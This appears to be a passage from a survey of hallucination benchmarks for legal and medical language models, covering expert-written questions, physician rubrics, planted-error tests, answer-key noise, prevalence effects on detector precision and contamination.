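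Another weakness of the strict rate is that RefChecker is bad at recognising contradictions in legal text. When Das and colleagues compared its labels with Jo's, its precision for contradictions was 2.6% on the GDPR and 24.2% on the civil code, which implies that it flagged about 71 claims as contradicted and Jo agreed on nine. It also missed 22 of the 31 contradictions Jo found. Contradictions were rare in this test because the claims came from approved answers, so its precision may be higher on ordinary model output. Even so, the strict rates rank the six systems more consistently across generated and expert questions than the broader rates do, with correlations of 0.74 for the GDPR and 0.77 for the civil code. Some of that consistency could come from RefChecker making the same mistakes on both sets of questions.

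## ExpertFactsQA and HealthBench Professional: questions and marking criteria written by experts

Experts wrote the material for ExpertFactsQA and HealthBench Professional, whereas ClaimRAG-LAW's lawyer reviewed what GPT-4 had written. Each ExpertFactsQA question has one clear answer. HealthBench Professional has no reference answers. Instead, physicians wrote a rubric for each task, which lists marking criteria and their points.

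### From a user's query to a question

ExpertFactsQA is a pair of Russian-language answering benchmarks, one for medicine and one for law. Yandex's Alice AI Team (2026), in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, describes how experts build them from questions that people put to Alice AI, the Russian company's assistant:

1. The team takes anonymised queries, favouring topics that come up often and on which its current model makes serious errors.
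2. Several models answer the queries, including in-house models, experimental versions and models from outside Yandex.
3. Experts look for factual errors in the answers and use them to write questions with one clear answer.
4. A second expert answers each question without seeing the first expert's answer.
5. If the two disagree, a third expert reviews the item and revises the question or the answer where necessary.

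Suppose a user writes that she has just lost her job and asks what she can do. One model's long reply includes the claim that she has three months to go to court. Article 392 of Russia's Labour Code sets a three-month limit for most disputes with an employer, but only one month for challenging a dismissal. A lawyer notices the error and writes the question "How long does an employee have to take an employer to court?", with the answer "one month". The second lawyer sees only the question and answers "three months". The third realises that both know the law but the question lacks a condition, and adds "over a dismissal".

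### What the blind second answer catches

A reviewer who read the question and the answer together might well have approved them. "One month" is right for dismissals, so a lawyer who sees that answer is likely to assume the question is about dismissals. A second expert who sees only the question can't infer the missing detail from the answer. That expert also has no suggested answer to follow, unlike the annotators in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, who saw GPT-4's labels.

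The process led to corrections in about 20% of cases, often because a question was ambiguous or lacked a condition. If the third expert reviewed only disagreements, the first two must have disagreed on at least that share of the questions, which is a lot for specialists who were trying to write unambiguous ones. This suggests that benchmarks whose reviewers only read finished items, as LegalHalBench's lawyers did with GPT-4-turbo's drafts, may contain many such flaws.

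Blind answering can't catch a mistake that both experts make. If each expert got one question in ten wrong and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on one question in a hundred, and the mistake would go unnoticed only if they gave the same wrong answer. But experts learn from the same textbooks and may both remember a rule that has since changed, so their mistakes are probably not independent.

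### What one clear answer leaves out

An LLM judge can grade these questions fairly reliably, because it only has to compare a short answer with "one month". But the questions leave out most of what the user wanted to know. Whether she should sue, negotiate or move on has no single correct answer, so the experts can't turn it into such a question. They also have to avoid points on which courts disagree, where a good answer would admit the uncertainty.

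Like LegalHalBench's reworded questions, the finished question also shows which fact matters. A model may give the right time limit when asked for it directly, but still get it wrong or omit it in a page of advice like the one that contained the original error.

A single reference answer probably suits medical questions less well than legal ones. Norman and colleagues had experts write reference answers to 64 questions about voting procedures and medical complaints. A question such as who can register to vote in Arizona has one correct answer because the law defines it. A patient's symptoms often have no single explanation until a doctor has run tests or tried a treatment. Norman and colleagues think the reference answer should reflect this.

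### Scores on ExpertFactsQA

The Alice AI Team tested base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. Each prompt included five example questions with answers before the test question.

| Base model | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| **AliceAI-Foundation-80B** | 63.6% | 49.6% |
| **DeepSeek-V4-Flash** | 60.7% | 40.5% |
| **Alice AI LLM 235B** | 59.9% | 46.5% |
| **Qwen3.5-35B** | 59.0% | 27.9% |
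| **GLM-4.5-Air** | 50.6% | 22.5% |
| **Nemotron-3-Super** | 42.3% | 24.3% |

These figures are shares of correct answers, not hallucination rates. But a base model prompted with five answered questions will nearly always attempt an answer, so most of the other responses are probably false statements rather than refusals.

Qwen3.5 was close to the best model in medicine but more than 20 points behind it in law, probably because medical facts are much the same in every language, while the legal questions presumably concern Russian law, which non-Russian developers have little reason to cover well.

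The scores are probably lower than they would be on ordinary questions, because the team chose topics on which its own model made serious errors. The team also used outside models to find errors, which reduces the risk that the questions target one model's weaknesses. But it doesn't name those models, so we can't tell which ones are at a disadvantage.

Yandex's own model may also have an advantage, because the team used ExpertFactsQA to compare training set-ups during development. For example, a new mix of training data raised a trial model's law score from 38.0% to 44.7%, and the team kept that mix. Yandex published two of its other benchmarks with the model but not this one, and its account of the method doesn't give the number of questions. Outsiders therefore can't check the answers or calculate how precise the scores are.

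### HalluHard, where experts only review the questions

Experts had a much smaller part in *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and coding. Of the 250 legal questions, 200 come from Magesh and colleagues' study of legal research tools. A model wrote the other 50 from past California bar exams, and a law student reviewed them. GPT-5-mini wrote the 250 medical questions from published clinical guidelines. Fan and colleagues say that domain experts reviewed all the generated questions, so they seem to count the law student as an expert.

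A light review does less harm in HalluHard than it would in ExpertFactsQA, because HalluHard has no answer key. A badly worded opening question leads to an odd conversation, but it doesn't make a correct answer count as wrong. The model under test must cite sources for its factual claims, and another model plays the user and asks follow-up questions. A judging system then splits the replies into claims and looks up the cited sources, reading them in full where necessary. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it.

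However, HalluHard doesn't test whether the model reached the right conclusion. One of its questions is about a mechanic on trial for assault. The night before the crime, he told a witness that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away, and the question is whether the witness may testify to this. In American law the testimony is generally admissible, because the hearsay rule has an exception for statements about a person's plans. A model could describe several real rules accurately, cite a source for each, and then wrongly conclude that the testimony is inadmissible. If it cited nothing for the conclusion, its hallucination rate could still be zero.

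Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, hallucinated in about 30% of its claims with web search and about 60% without. To test the judging system, two postgraduates labelled more than 120 claims, which took around 10 hours. The system matched their agreed labels 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 87.9% on whether the reference supported the claim. The postgraduates agreed with each other on 92.5% of the judgements about support. All the labelled claims came from the research questions, so the test is only indirect evidence of the system's accuracy in law and medicine.

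### How a rubric works

OpenAI's original HealthBench consists mostly of conversations like those patients have with a chatbot. HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, has 525 tasks for clinicians, selected from 15,079 conversations, as Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) report in *MDIA*. The tasks come from 190 physicians in more than 50 countries. Some are consultations about diagnosis or treatment, some involve writing and documentation, and the rest require a search for medical evidence. Becker's Physician Leadership's *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* also mentions several levels of physician scoring and targeted filtering.

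Each criterion in a rubric is a statement that a grader can mark as met or not met. Its points are negative if it describes something that the answer should not do. In the original HealthBench, they range from −10 to 10. The score for one task is:

Score = points for all criteria met / all positive points available

Suppose a family doctor asks a model to draft advice for the parents of a child with an ear infection. A short rubric, made up for illustration, might be:

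| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| **Recommends medicine for pain and fever** | 4 |
| **Names at least one of these reasons to come back: swelling behind the ear, drowsiness, a stiff neck** | 6 |
| **Says that every ear infection needs antibiotics** | −5 |

A draft that recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen, and tells the parents to come back if they see swelling behind the ear, scores 10 out of 10. If it also says that every ear infection needs antibiotics, it loses 5 points and scores 50%.

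OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 as the grader. Long answers can meet more criteria because they say more, so the official score includes an adjustment for length. *InclusionMed* (2026), a set of medical tests that includes HealthBench Professional, uses the same adjustment.

Rubrics avoid some of the limits of ExpertFactsQA. The draft for the parents can be warm or brisk without affecting the score, and a physician can award points to a response that admits uncertainty or asks for a missing fact.

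### Are the criteria good ones?

A medically correct criterion can still measure an answer badly. In the example, a draft that names one warning sign gets the same 6 points as one that names all three. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, split such criteria into separate ones of equal value and had the same grader mark the same answers again. The draft that mentions only swelling would then get 2 of the 6 points, and its score would fall from 100% to 60%.

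On the HealthBench Professional tasks that contained an "at least one" criterion, splitting that criterion lowered scores by 8 to 16 points. On tasks with an "all of the following" criterion, splitting raised scores by about 19 points, because answers could now get partial credit. Overall, splitting both kinds lowered the scores of six models by only 0.6 to 2.9 points and didn't change their ranking.

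Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing separate criteria from the start, though they accept that the physician may have meant "at least one". The right choice depends on whether the reader needs every item on the list. Parents need to know all three warning signs, but a doctor needs only one of three equally good antibiotics.

They also had five models look for gaps in the rubrics. In 89.1% of tasks, a majority of the models flagged a missing criterion for something the request implied. The models often flagged different rubrics, and no clinician checked the results, so the figure is only a rough sign that gaps are common. Gaps would not be surprising, since each task has only about two criteria.

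### Physicians' answers and models' answers

Physicians scored 43.7% on HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1%, and ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for doctors, scored 59.0%. Answers lose points for omitting something on the list of marking criteria as well as for errors, so the physicians' score doesn't mean they were wrong more than half the time. Before ChatGPT for Clinicians launched, doctors tried it in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. The benchmark's tasks are deliberately difficult, but much of the gap between 59.0% and 99.6% probably exists because the benchmark also marks answers on completeness.

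How testers run the benchmark also affects the scores. In 115 of the 525 tasks, the user sends a follow-up message, such as a request for a table of permitted foods after a question about a diet. The standard test code sends the model only the last message, which doesn't specify the diet. When Cruz and Rey-Blanco sent the whole conversation, their own system's score rose from 61.0% to 66.0% with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader. A later version of the system scored 62.7% with GPT-5.4 as the grader. They count this as a lead over ChatGPT for Clinicians, but acknowledge that the difference is within the margin of error and that they don't know how OpenAI handled follow-up messages.

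Doctors also write differently from models, which counted against the physician in the case study by Norman and colleagues. He averaged 5.25 on the metric for speculative claims, compared with 0.71 for GPT-3.5. On the metric for references to evidence, he averaged 0 and GPT-3.5 averaged 1.78.

On the voting questions, by contrast, the expert's answers received a lower hallucination score than GPT-3.5's (9.2 versus 11.0), so the metrics did not penalise experts in general.

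A rubric doesn't penalise doctors' style in this way, because hedges and missing citations lose points only if a physician decided they should. But it may still favour models' longer answers.

The models' lead also appears when physicians, rather than LLM judges using rubrics, rate the answers. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians wrote answers to health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated those of GPT-5.5 Instant higher than the physicians' on accuracy, completeness and communication. It also found that the model missed fewer signs of serious illness. OpenAI was testing its own model and doesn't say whether the panel looked up individual claims. Even so, writing questions or criteria may be a better use of experts' time than writing reference answers.

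### Planted errors that didn't lower the score

Farrow and colleagues tested whether a rubric score falls when someone adds a dangerous error to an answer. OpenAI's o3 answered 500 questions from HealthBench, 514 from HealthBench Professional and 521 from LiveMedBench. Two models then selected which of 13 kinds of error could fit each answer, and the researchers used only the kinds that both models selected.

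Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite inserted one error at a time and left the rest of the answer unchanged. Its instructions did not include the rubric, so it could not target or avoid particular criteria. Software checked the edit, and another model checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. This produced 1,921 pairs of original and altered answers for HealthBench, 1,723 for HealthBench Professional and 2,700 for LiveMedBench. A grader then marked each version separately with the benchmark's rubric.

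On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. In the paper's opening example, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored the same as the safe original.

HealthBench did best, with a paired AUROC of 0.599. This is the share of pairs in which the original answer scored higher than the altered one, with ties counted as half, so the original won only about 20 percentage points more of the pairs than the altered answer did. HealthBench Professional was close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. Its rubrics average 2.16 criteria, compared with 11.45 in the HealthBench sample, so they mention far fewer of the facts that an error could change.

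HealthBench's rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. The rubrics often covered errors that a physician would expect, such as telling someone with a serious symptom to wait. They did badly at catching wrong doses and thresholds, which the clinicians who reviewed a sample all considered important.

Some of the ties are reasonable, because the clinicians did not consider every error important. Nobody had checked o3's original answers, so some of them may also have contained errors. But the choice of grader doesn't explain the result, because ties were again the most common outcome when two other models regraded 2,039 HealthBench pairs.

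### Why a list of expected points misses an unexpected error

One altered HealthBench answer was about a child's ear infection. The original suggested "acetaminophen or ibuprofen" (acetaminophen is paracetamol), and the altered version suggested aspirin, which can give children Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness. The altered answer still recommends a medicine for pain and fever, so it could keep all 4 points under the made-up rubric above.

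A more specific criterion, "recommends paracetamol or ibuprofen", would solve this problem, but the rubric could still miss other errors. Suppose the answer recommends paracetamol and tells the parents to give a dose every hour. The answer meets the criterion, and no other criterion covers how often to give the medicine. To catch this error, the physician would have had to include the correct interval in the rubric. A physician can list the few points that a good answer needs, but can't anticipate every false statement that a model might add.

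A rubric mostly measures recall, the share of expected points that an answer includes. Hallucination is closer to a failure of precision, because it concerns how many of the answer's statements are false. Negative criteria account for some false statements, but only for mistakes the physician anticipated.

A general criterion such as "Is the answer factually correct?" covers every possible error in theory, but the grader has to find the error without help and may not have the medical knowledge to do so. On HealthBench, question-specific criteria had an AUROC of 0.61, compared with 0.54 for general ones. The specific criteria helped only if they stated the fact altered by the error.

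An altered answer can even score higher than the original, because graders are not perfectly consistent and some errors may happen to meet a criterion. For example, if a rubric gives points for advice to see a doctor, an answer that wrongly tells someone with a tension headache to go to the emergency department could score higher.

### Adding error criteria or checking every claim

Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to catch more of these errors. The first was to add a criterion for each of their 13 kinds of error. The new criteria detected 90.6% of fabricated evidence, 86.4% of unnecessary emergency advice and 61.8% of treatment errors. This test favoured the new criteria, because they described exactly the kinds of error the researchers had planted. The grader often flagged real studies as fabricated, particularly if they were published after its training data ended.

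In the second method, a model splits the answer into claims, searches the web for each one and checks whether the results support it, so nobody has to predict the errors. Farrow and colleagues applied this to 380 HealthBench pairs in which the rubric had given both versions the same score. The system extracted the planted error as a claim in 88.7% of cases and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It did best on fabricated evidence, wrong doses and unsupported extra diagnoses, which rubrics handle badly.

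However, it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Some of these claims may be real mistakes by o3, but a physician would have to check them. Farrow and colleagues suggest searching a collection of medical literature instead of the open web, which might reduce false alarms but would cost more.

Until claim checks are more reliable, they are probably best used alongside a rubric and scored separately. In a combined score, thoroughness could offset a dangerous dosing error. OpenAI already tracks possible factual errors in ChatGPT's health responses separately from its rubric scores, and in June 2026 it said the share of responses with a flagged problem had fallen by 71% in two months. It did not publish the share itself, so the fall could be from 10% to 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

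## How construction choices change what a benchmark measures

The nine main benchmarks described so far differ in who wrote the questions, who decided what counts as correct, and how much of that work experts checked.

| Benchmark | Source of questions or text | Author of reference or label | Expert checks | Agreement reported | What a score means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LegalHalBench** | Law-firm enquiries, criminal judgments | GPT-4-turbo, corrected by lawyers; courts | Six lawyers, over 200 hours | None for the references | How accurately a model quotes statutes, and whether its advice fits them |
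| **MedHalu** | Three older sets of health questions | The instruction given to GPT-3.5 | Three reviewers each for 500 of 2,077 answers | Kappa of 0.83 with the intended labels | How well a system spots answers that GPT-3.5 got wrong on request |
| **MHB** | Medical conversations and case reports, with traps | Gemini 2.5 Pro | At least two physicians per item | None | Share of criteria failed on questions with a trap |
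| **LePhantomCite** | Court briefs, older model answers | Researchers, who planted errors or checked answers | A second expert for 40 labels | 95% on those 40 | How well a system finds bad citations in short passages |
| **PARCEL** | New York court decisions | The instruction given to a model | None by lawyers | None | Share of claims sorted correctly with the full decision at hand |
| **MedHallu** | Biomedical research abstracts | The instruction given to Qwen2.5-14B | None for the wrong answers | None | How well a system spots wrong answers that fooled other models |
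| **ClaimRAG-LAW** | GPT-4, from statutes | GPT-4 | One lawyer | Impossible with one reviewer | Share of claims or answers without support |
| **ExpertFactsQA** | Experts, from models' errors | Experts | A second expert answers blind, a third settles differences | None, but about 20% of items needed correction | Share of short factual questions answered correctly |
| **HealthBench Professional** | Physicians' conversations | Physicians, as marking criteria | Several levels of physician scoring | 22.5% disagreement on the original HealthBench | Share of the available points earned |

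Few agreement figures are available, and those for MedHalu and LePhantomCite cover only part of their answer keys. A score can therefore be high or low for reasons that have little to do with the model.

### How common the errors are

A detector's precision depends on prevalence, the share of items that contain a hallucination. It also depends on recall and on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound items that the detector flags:

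Precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-alarm rate)

The table shows what happens when a hypothetical detector checks 1,000 citations, catching 84% of the hallucinated ones and wrongly flagging 10% of the sound ones. Liu and colleagues measured the 84% recall for GPT-5 with search tools, and the 10% is an assumption.

| | 50% hallucinated | 6.57% hallucinated |
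|---|---|---|
| **Hallucinated citations** | 500 | 66 |
| **Hallucinated citations caught** | 420 | 55 |
| **Sound citations flagged** | 50 | 93 |
| **Precision** | 89% | 37% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but most of its alarms in the second column are false. The 6.57% is the share of GPT-5.1's citations that were fabricated or mismatched when Liu and colleagues asked it to draft legal documents. The share in filed briefs could be higher, because this figure leaves out misquotes and misstated holdings, or lower, because some lawyers check their drafts.

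The prevalence of errors also depends on whether one counts excerpts or citations. Half of LePhantomCite's 1,000 excerpts from briefs contain a planted error, but only 1,107 of the 4,499 citations in the whole benchmark (25%) are faulty.

The 10% false-alarm rate understated GPT-5's false alarms. If the test passages resemble the rest of the benchmark, they contain about 1,020 sound citations, and GPT-5 raised about 385 false alarms on them. At that rate, its precision would fall from 41% in the test to about 14% on drafts like GPT-5.1's. Claude Code raised about 62 false alarms, and its precision would fall from 76% to about 42%. A court screening filings should therefore ask how many false alarms a system raises per 100 sound citations, because precision on a benchmark can be much higher than precision on real filings.

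F1 scores have the same problem. A detector that flags every item has an F1 of 0.67 if half of the items are hallucinated, but only 0.12 if 6.57% are. On MedHallu, an F1 of 0.64 would therefore be worse than flagging every item, but it would be quite good on a set with fewer hallucinated items.

### Hallucinations in real conversations

Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (*Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, 2025) built AuthenHallu, a benchmark for hallucination detectors, from conversations that people had with 25 models between April and August 2023. They kept English conversations with exactly two questions and two replies, removed unsafe ones, and sampled 400 across topics. Of the 800 replies, 251 (31.4%) contained a hallucination. The rate was 60% for questions about mathematics.

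The 31.4% hallucination rate depends on a broad definition of hallucination. In one case, a user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model explained what amphetamines are. Ren and colleagues count this reply as a hallucination because it strays from the question, though it looks more like a polite refusal. Without the 85 replies they put in this category, the rate would be 20.8%.

The 31.4% figure comes from conversations with old models about general topics, and the sample leaves out requests for stories and code, so it is not an estimate for law or medicine. The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Three annotators with computing backgrounds labelled the first 200 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.591, and one of them labelled the other 200 alone.

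Still, AuthenHallu differs considerably from the medical sets whose errors were generated on request. Less than a third of its replies are hallucinated, compared with about 74% of MedHalu's answers that are labeled as such. Most of its errors contradict known facts, while three quarters of MedHallu's are meant to be misreadings of the question. The best single detector that Ren and colleagues tested on individual replies, Qwen3-32B, had an F1 of 0.64, compared with 0.48 for flagging every reply.

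Chen and colleagues compared the same detectors on natural and planted errors. The planted errors came from HaluEval, a general benchmark for which GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request. The natural errors came from their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, which has 3,224 answers from three models to questions with a reference text, such as a web page, Wikipedia article or medical document. About 35% of the answers are hallucinated, but this is not quite a natural rate because the researchers favoured questions on which one model's answer shared little wording with the correct one.

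An LLM judge had an F1 of 0.825 on HaluEval and 0.694 on TRIVIA+. More than half of this drop could be due to the smaller share of hallucinated answers in TRIVIA+, which is 35% compared with 50% in HaluEval. If the judge's recall and false-alarm rate had stayed the same, this difference alone would have lowered its F1 to about 0.75.

A detector that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval and 0.663 on TRIVIA+. The share of hallucinated answers in each benchmark can't explain this gap, because the detector raised almost no false alarms on HaluEval, so a different mix of answers would hardly have changed its score there. It probably learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes when asked to give a wrong answer, which is little help in detecting unprompted errors.

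### Errors in the answer key

Wrong labels lower the score of a good detector. If the detector's true accuracy is a, a share e of the yes-or-no labels is wrong, and the two kinds of mistake are independent, then:

Measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

A detector's measured score counts the items on which the detector and the label are both right, plus those on which both are wrong and therefore agree. With 5% wrong labels, a detector that is right 95% of the time scores 90.5%, and a perfect detector scores 95%.

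Independent label errors don't change the expected ranking of detectors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a detector with a true accuracy of 95% would score 90.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 90% would score 86%, so the gap would shrink from 5 points to 4.5.

If the detector's mistakes are not independent of the labeling mistakes, the measured accuracy of the 95% detector could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. It would be 90% if the detector were right on every mislabeled item, and 100% if its mistakes fell on exactly those items.

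A very high score also limits how many labels can be wrong. Gemini 3 Flash Preview agreed with 97% of the labels that Demir and Canbaz gave PARCEL's claims, so at most about 3% of the labels are wrong if Gemini's mistakes are independent of the mistakes in the labels. The limit doesn't hold if Gemini also wrote the claims and made some of the same mistakes.

Known error rates can be much higher than 5%. When Liu and colleagues checked borrowed labels by hand for LePhantomCite, most of the "sound" labels were wrong. For *ClinicalBench* (2026), a test about hospital records, a model wrote 400 reference answers, and no physician reviewed them. The researchers then corrected 54 (13.5%), which they describe as the most egregious errors, and used the corrected version for all their published results. They still plan a version validated by physicians.

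Older tests also contain errors in their answer keys. For *MedicalAgentsBench for Complex Medical Reasoning* (2025), medical students screened questions from existing sets. One question was about which cranial nerve is associated with chewing. The correct answer is the fifth, but the answer key listed a different nerve, so the researchers dropped the question.

### Deliberately wrong labels in TRIVIA+

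Chen and colleagues tested the effect of label errors by adding some to TRIVIA+. For the clean labels, they trained 18 annotators to mark each sentence of an answer as supported or not. A single annotator was right only about 77% of the time, so the researchers used the majority of up to six votes per sentence.

They then made four noisy versions of the labels:

- **One dissenter:** they picked an annotator at random and used that person's label wherever it differed from the final one, adding more annotators if necessary.
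- **Mixed dissent:** they replaced random final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed.
- **Random flips:** they reversed random labels.
- **LLM labels:** a language model labelled every answer.

The table shows each detector's accuracy on each set of test labels. SelfCheckGPT asks a model the same question several times and looks for inconsistencies.

| Detector | Clean labels | One dissenter | Mixed dissent | Random flips | LLM labels |
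|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLM judge** | 74.9% | 72.4% | 70.7% | 66.4% | – |
| **Judge with examples** | 73.8% | 71.6% | 68.4% | 65.6% | 93.0% |
| **Judge with optimised prompt** | 71.8% | 69.9% | 67.0% | 64.8% | 91.3% |
| **SelfCheckGPT** | 75.7% | 71.0% | 69.2% | 57.8% | 74.7% |
| **Fine-tuned detector** | 72.7% | 71.6% | 66.5% | 60.5% | 68.5% |

The formula works well for random flips, which reversed 15% of the labels. It predicts accuracies of 67.4%, 66.7% and 65.3% for the three judges, about a point or less above the measured values. The other two detectors lost more accuracy. Chen and colleagues set those detectors' thresholds to maximise F1, and the threshold that maximises F1 on noisy labels probably gives poor accuracy.

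Human labeling errors lowered detectors' scores less than randomly flipped labels did. Annotators tend to make mistakes on difficult answers, where detectors also make mistakes, so a detector's wrong result sometimes matches a wrong label. As a result, a benchmark with human labeling errors may look more reliable than it is.

Wrong labels did less harm in training. On clean test labels, the fine-tuned detector's F1 was 0.663 after training on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 after training on noisy ones. Random noise and noise concentrated on particular items were about equally harmful in this experiment, although Chen and colleagues say in their introduction that concentrated noise, unlike random noise, hinders detectors.

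### When labels come from the system under test

The most worrying number in the table is the 93.0% in the last column, which is the score of the judge with examples. Chen and colleagues give 15% as the noise level for all four versions, but about a quarter of the language model's labels were wrong (74.9% were right). If these errors were independent, the judge should have scored about 62%.

The detector scored 93.0% because the labels were apparently the verdicts of the same judge without the examples. The two versions mostly make the same mistakes, so a team with only these labels would believe that its detector was wrong on 7% of answers, when it was wrong on 26%.

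A benchmark may have a weaker form of this dependence whenever one model has several roles. For LegalHalBench, GPT-4-turbo both drafted the answers and judged other models' advice. DetectorEval, a legal detector benchmark, may have a stronger form.

*HalluDetect* (Anaokar, Ganatra and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding hallucinations in a chatbot that advises consumers in India. To test the system, legal experts held 115 conversations with the chatbot, and annotators marked the hallucinations, about four per conversation. According to the main text, the annotators did this "using HalluDetect", the system being tested. According to an appendix, which mentions no tool, the legal experts annotated the conversations themselves. The two accounts are compatible, so the experts probably saw HalluDetect's output, but the paper doesn't confirm this.

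| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HalluDetect with GPT-4o mini** | 54.3% | 94.3% | 68.9% |
| **HalluDetect with Llama 3.1** | 54.6% | 80.6% | 65.1% |
| **LettuceDetect** | 30.6% | 96.9% | 46.5% |
| **HHEM 2.1** | 27.9% | 98.4% | 43.5% |

If the annotators did start from HalluDetect's flags, the bias would probably affect recall most. People who check a list of flagged sentences tend to read the rest less carefully, so errors the system missed are more likely to be missing from the answer key. If HalluDetect and the annotators both overlooked one error for every four in the key, the true recall of the GPT-4o mini version would be about 75%.

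Gaps in the answer key affect precision less, because a second group of evaluators judged each flagged passage directly. These evaluators also listed errors that the detectors had missed, which should have filled some of the gaps. HalluDetect's recall is below 100%, so people did find some of the errors it missed. In one, the chatbot gave a false street address for an airline's office.

Another problem with the precision figures is that HalluDetect and the evaluators followed similar rules. The evaluators' instructions exempted the National Consumer Helpline number, which the chatbot gives routinely, and general advice such as seeing a lawyer. They had to count any other phone number as a hallucination if it was not in the source documents or the conversation, even if it was correct. HalluDetect's prompts contain nearly the same exemptions and are just as strict about contact details. The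 two competing systems were built for single answers and had no such instructions, and LettuceDetect flagged even polite offers of help.

Most of these rules are sensible, since a phrase like "feel free to ask" shouldn't be flagged as a hallucination. But some of HalluDetect's lead comes from being built with information about how the evaluators would mark. Anaokar and colleagues could have removed the exempt sentences from every system's output before comparing the systems.

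Dependence can also enter through the choice of questions. For *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) tested 17 models on 1,153 Arabic questions and kept only the 327 on which at least three models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 new questions of the kinds that had caused hallucinations, without testing them first. The resulting test is demanding, but hallucination rates on it are a poor guide to rates on Arabic questions in general. In the original pool, two models or fewer hallucinated on 72% of the questions. The 327 questions are also biased against the 17 models used to select them, so a new model could look better than it is. Selection matters even without such a filter, as in ClaimRAG-LAW, where the ranking of systems changed when a lawyer wrote the questions.

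### Answers that depend on place and time

HalluScore originally had a category for law. Alansari and Luqman dropped it because legal rules vary between Arab countries, so a question could have several correct answers.

Removing the law questions made the answer key more reliable, but the benchmark no longer covers law as a subject, even though its introduction names law as an area where hallucinations can do harm. A less drastic solution would have been to name a country and a year in each legal question so that it had only one answer. One of the remaining economics questions already does this. It asks for the rate of value-added tax in Qatar in 2025, which is really a question about tax law. Writing the answers to such questions would, however, require someone who knows each country's law.

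A date in the question also keeps the answer correct if a statute or a medical guideline later changes. There seems to be no published figure for how many answers in any legal or medical hallucination benchmark such changes have made outdated.

Some researchers remove questions whose answers may be outdated because the law has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on how models handle changes in statutes, describes GerLayQA, a set of about 21,000 questions that laypeople asked in a German forum, with answers by lawyers. The raw data ran from 2004 to 2023, and the dataset's makers removed question-answer pairs if the statutes cited in the answer had been amended. This filter doesn't remove answers that a new court ruling has made wrong. It does remove the questions that would show whether a model knows the current law or an old version of it.

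*Asking For An Old Friend* points out that recent questions are not enough to test whether a model knows a statute has changed. If the old and new versions lead to the same answer, the model can be right without knowing about the change.

ASCOBench, a benchmark in *SentryLine* (2026), tests directly for outdated knowledge. It covers breast and prostate cancer, for which the American Society of Clinical Oncology updates its guidelines continually. Some questions name an outdated standard of treatment next to the current one. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and answers from 57 guideline documents, with a page reference for each answer. Two clinicians then accepted, revised or rewrote the answers in 105 three-question conversations.

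The page references should make updates easier, because the researchers can see which answers rely on a page that has changed. But a clinician still has to reread those answers after each revision, or the benchmark will start to count answers that follow the outdated standard as correct.

Other researchers propose rebuilding the whole test. *ChJGBench* (2026), the set of Chinese cases on which PoliLegalLM did well, reflects the law at one point in time, so the paper suggests rerunning its software periodically to add new judgments.

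When experts check a benchmark's entries, their review takes more work than the software. For *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), 15 physicians reviewed 750 generated entries, with two assigned to each entry, for a total of up to 1,500 reviews. A third clinician settled some of the disagreements, and 75 entries were still dropped because their reviews were incomplete. A new edition of the same size and quality would require the same work again.

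### Questions that models have seen before

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test material, so the model may reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Legal benchmarks are particularly vulnerable because many courts publish their judgments. ChJGBench's makers removed duplicates but acknowledge that they can't determine whether the models were trained on the cases, particularly when a company keeps its training data secret.

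*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) tests whether a model relies on recognising a case. It uses 406 questions from CaseHOLD, in which a model reads a passage from a U.S. court opinion and picks the correct description of a cited case from five options. The researchers replaced the names and citations with fictitious ones, removed the citation, or showed only the citation.

| What the model saw | Jev 1.14 | pplx-decider v1.2 | d1-ultra |
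|---|---|---|---|
| **Unchanged passage** | 78.8% | 90.1% | 86.2% |
| **Passage with fictitious names** | 77.1% | 89.4% | 84.0% |
| **Passage without the citation** | 78.3% | 87.7% | 83.3% |
| **Nothing but the citation** | 45.3% | 71.2% | 63.1% |

Guessing would give 20%, so all three models can clearly identify many of the cases from their citations. Yet fictitious names lower their scores by only 0.7 to 2.2 points. When the models are given the passage, their answers seem to depend little on memory.

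The test doesn't rule out that a model could still recognise a passage by its wording, which stays mostly the same when the names are changed. The result may not apply to benchmarks where the model answers questions without a passage to read. LegalHalBench's citation metric, for example, mostly measures how well a model remembers statutes.

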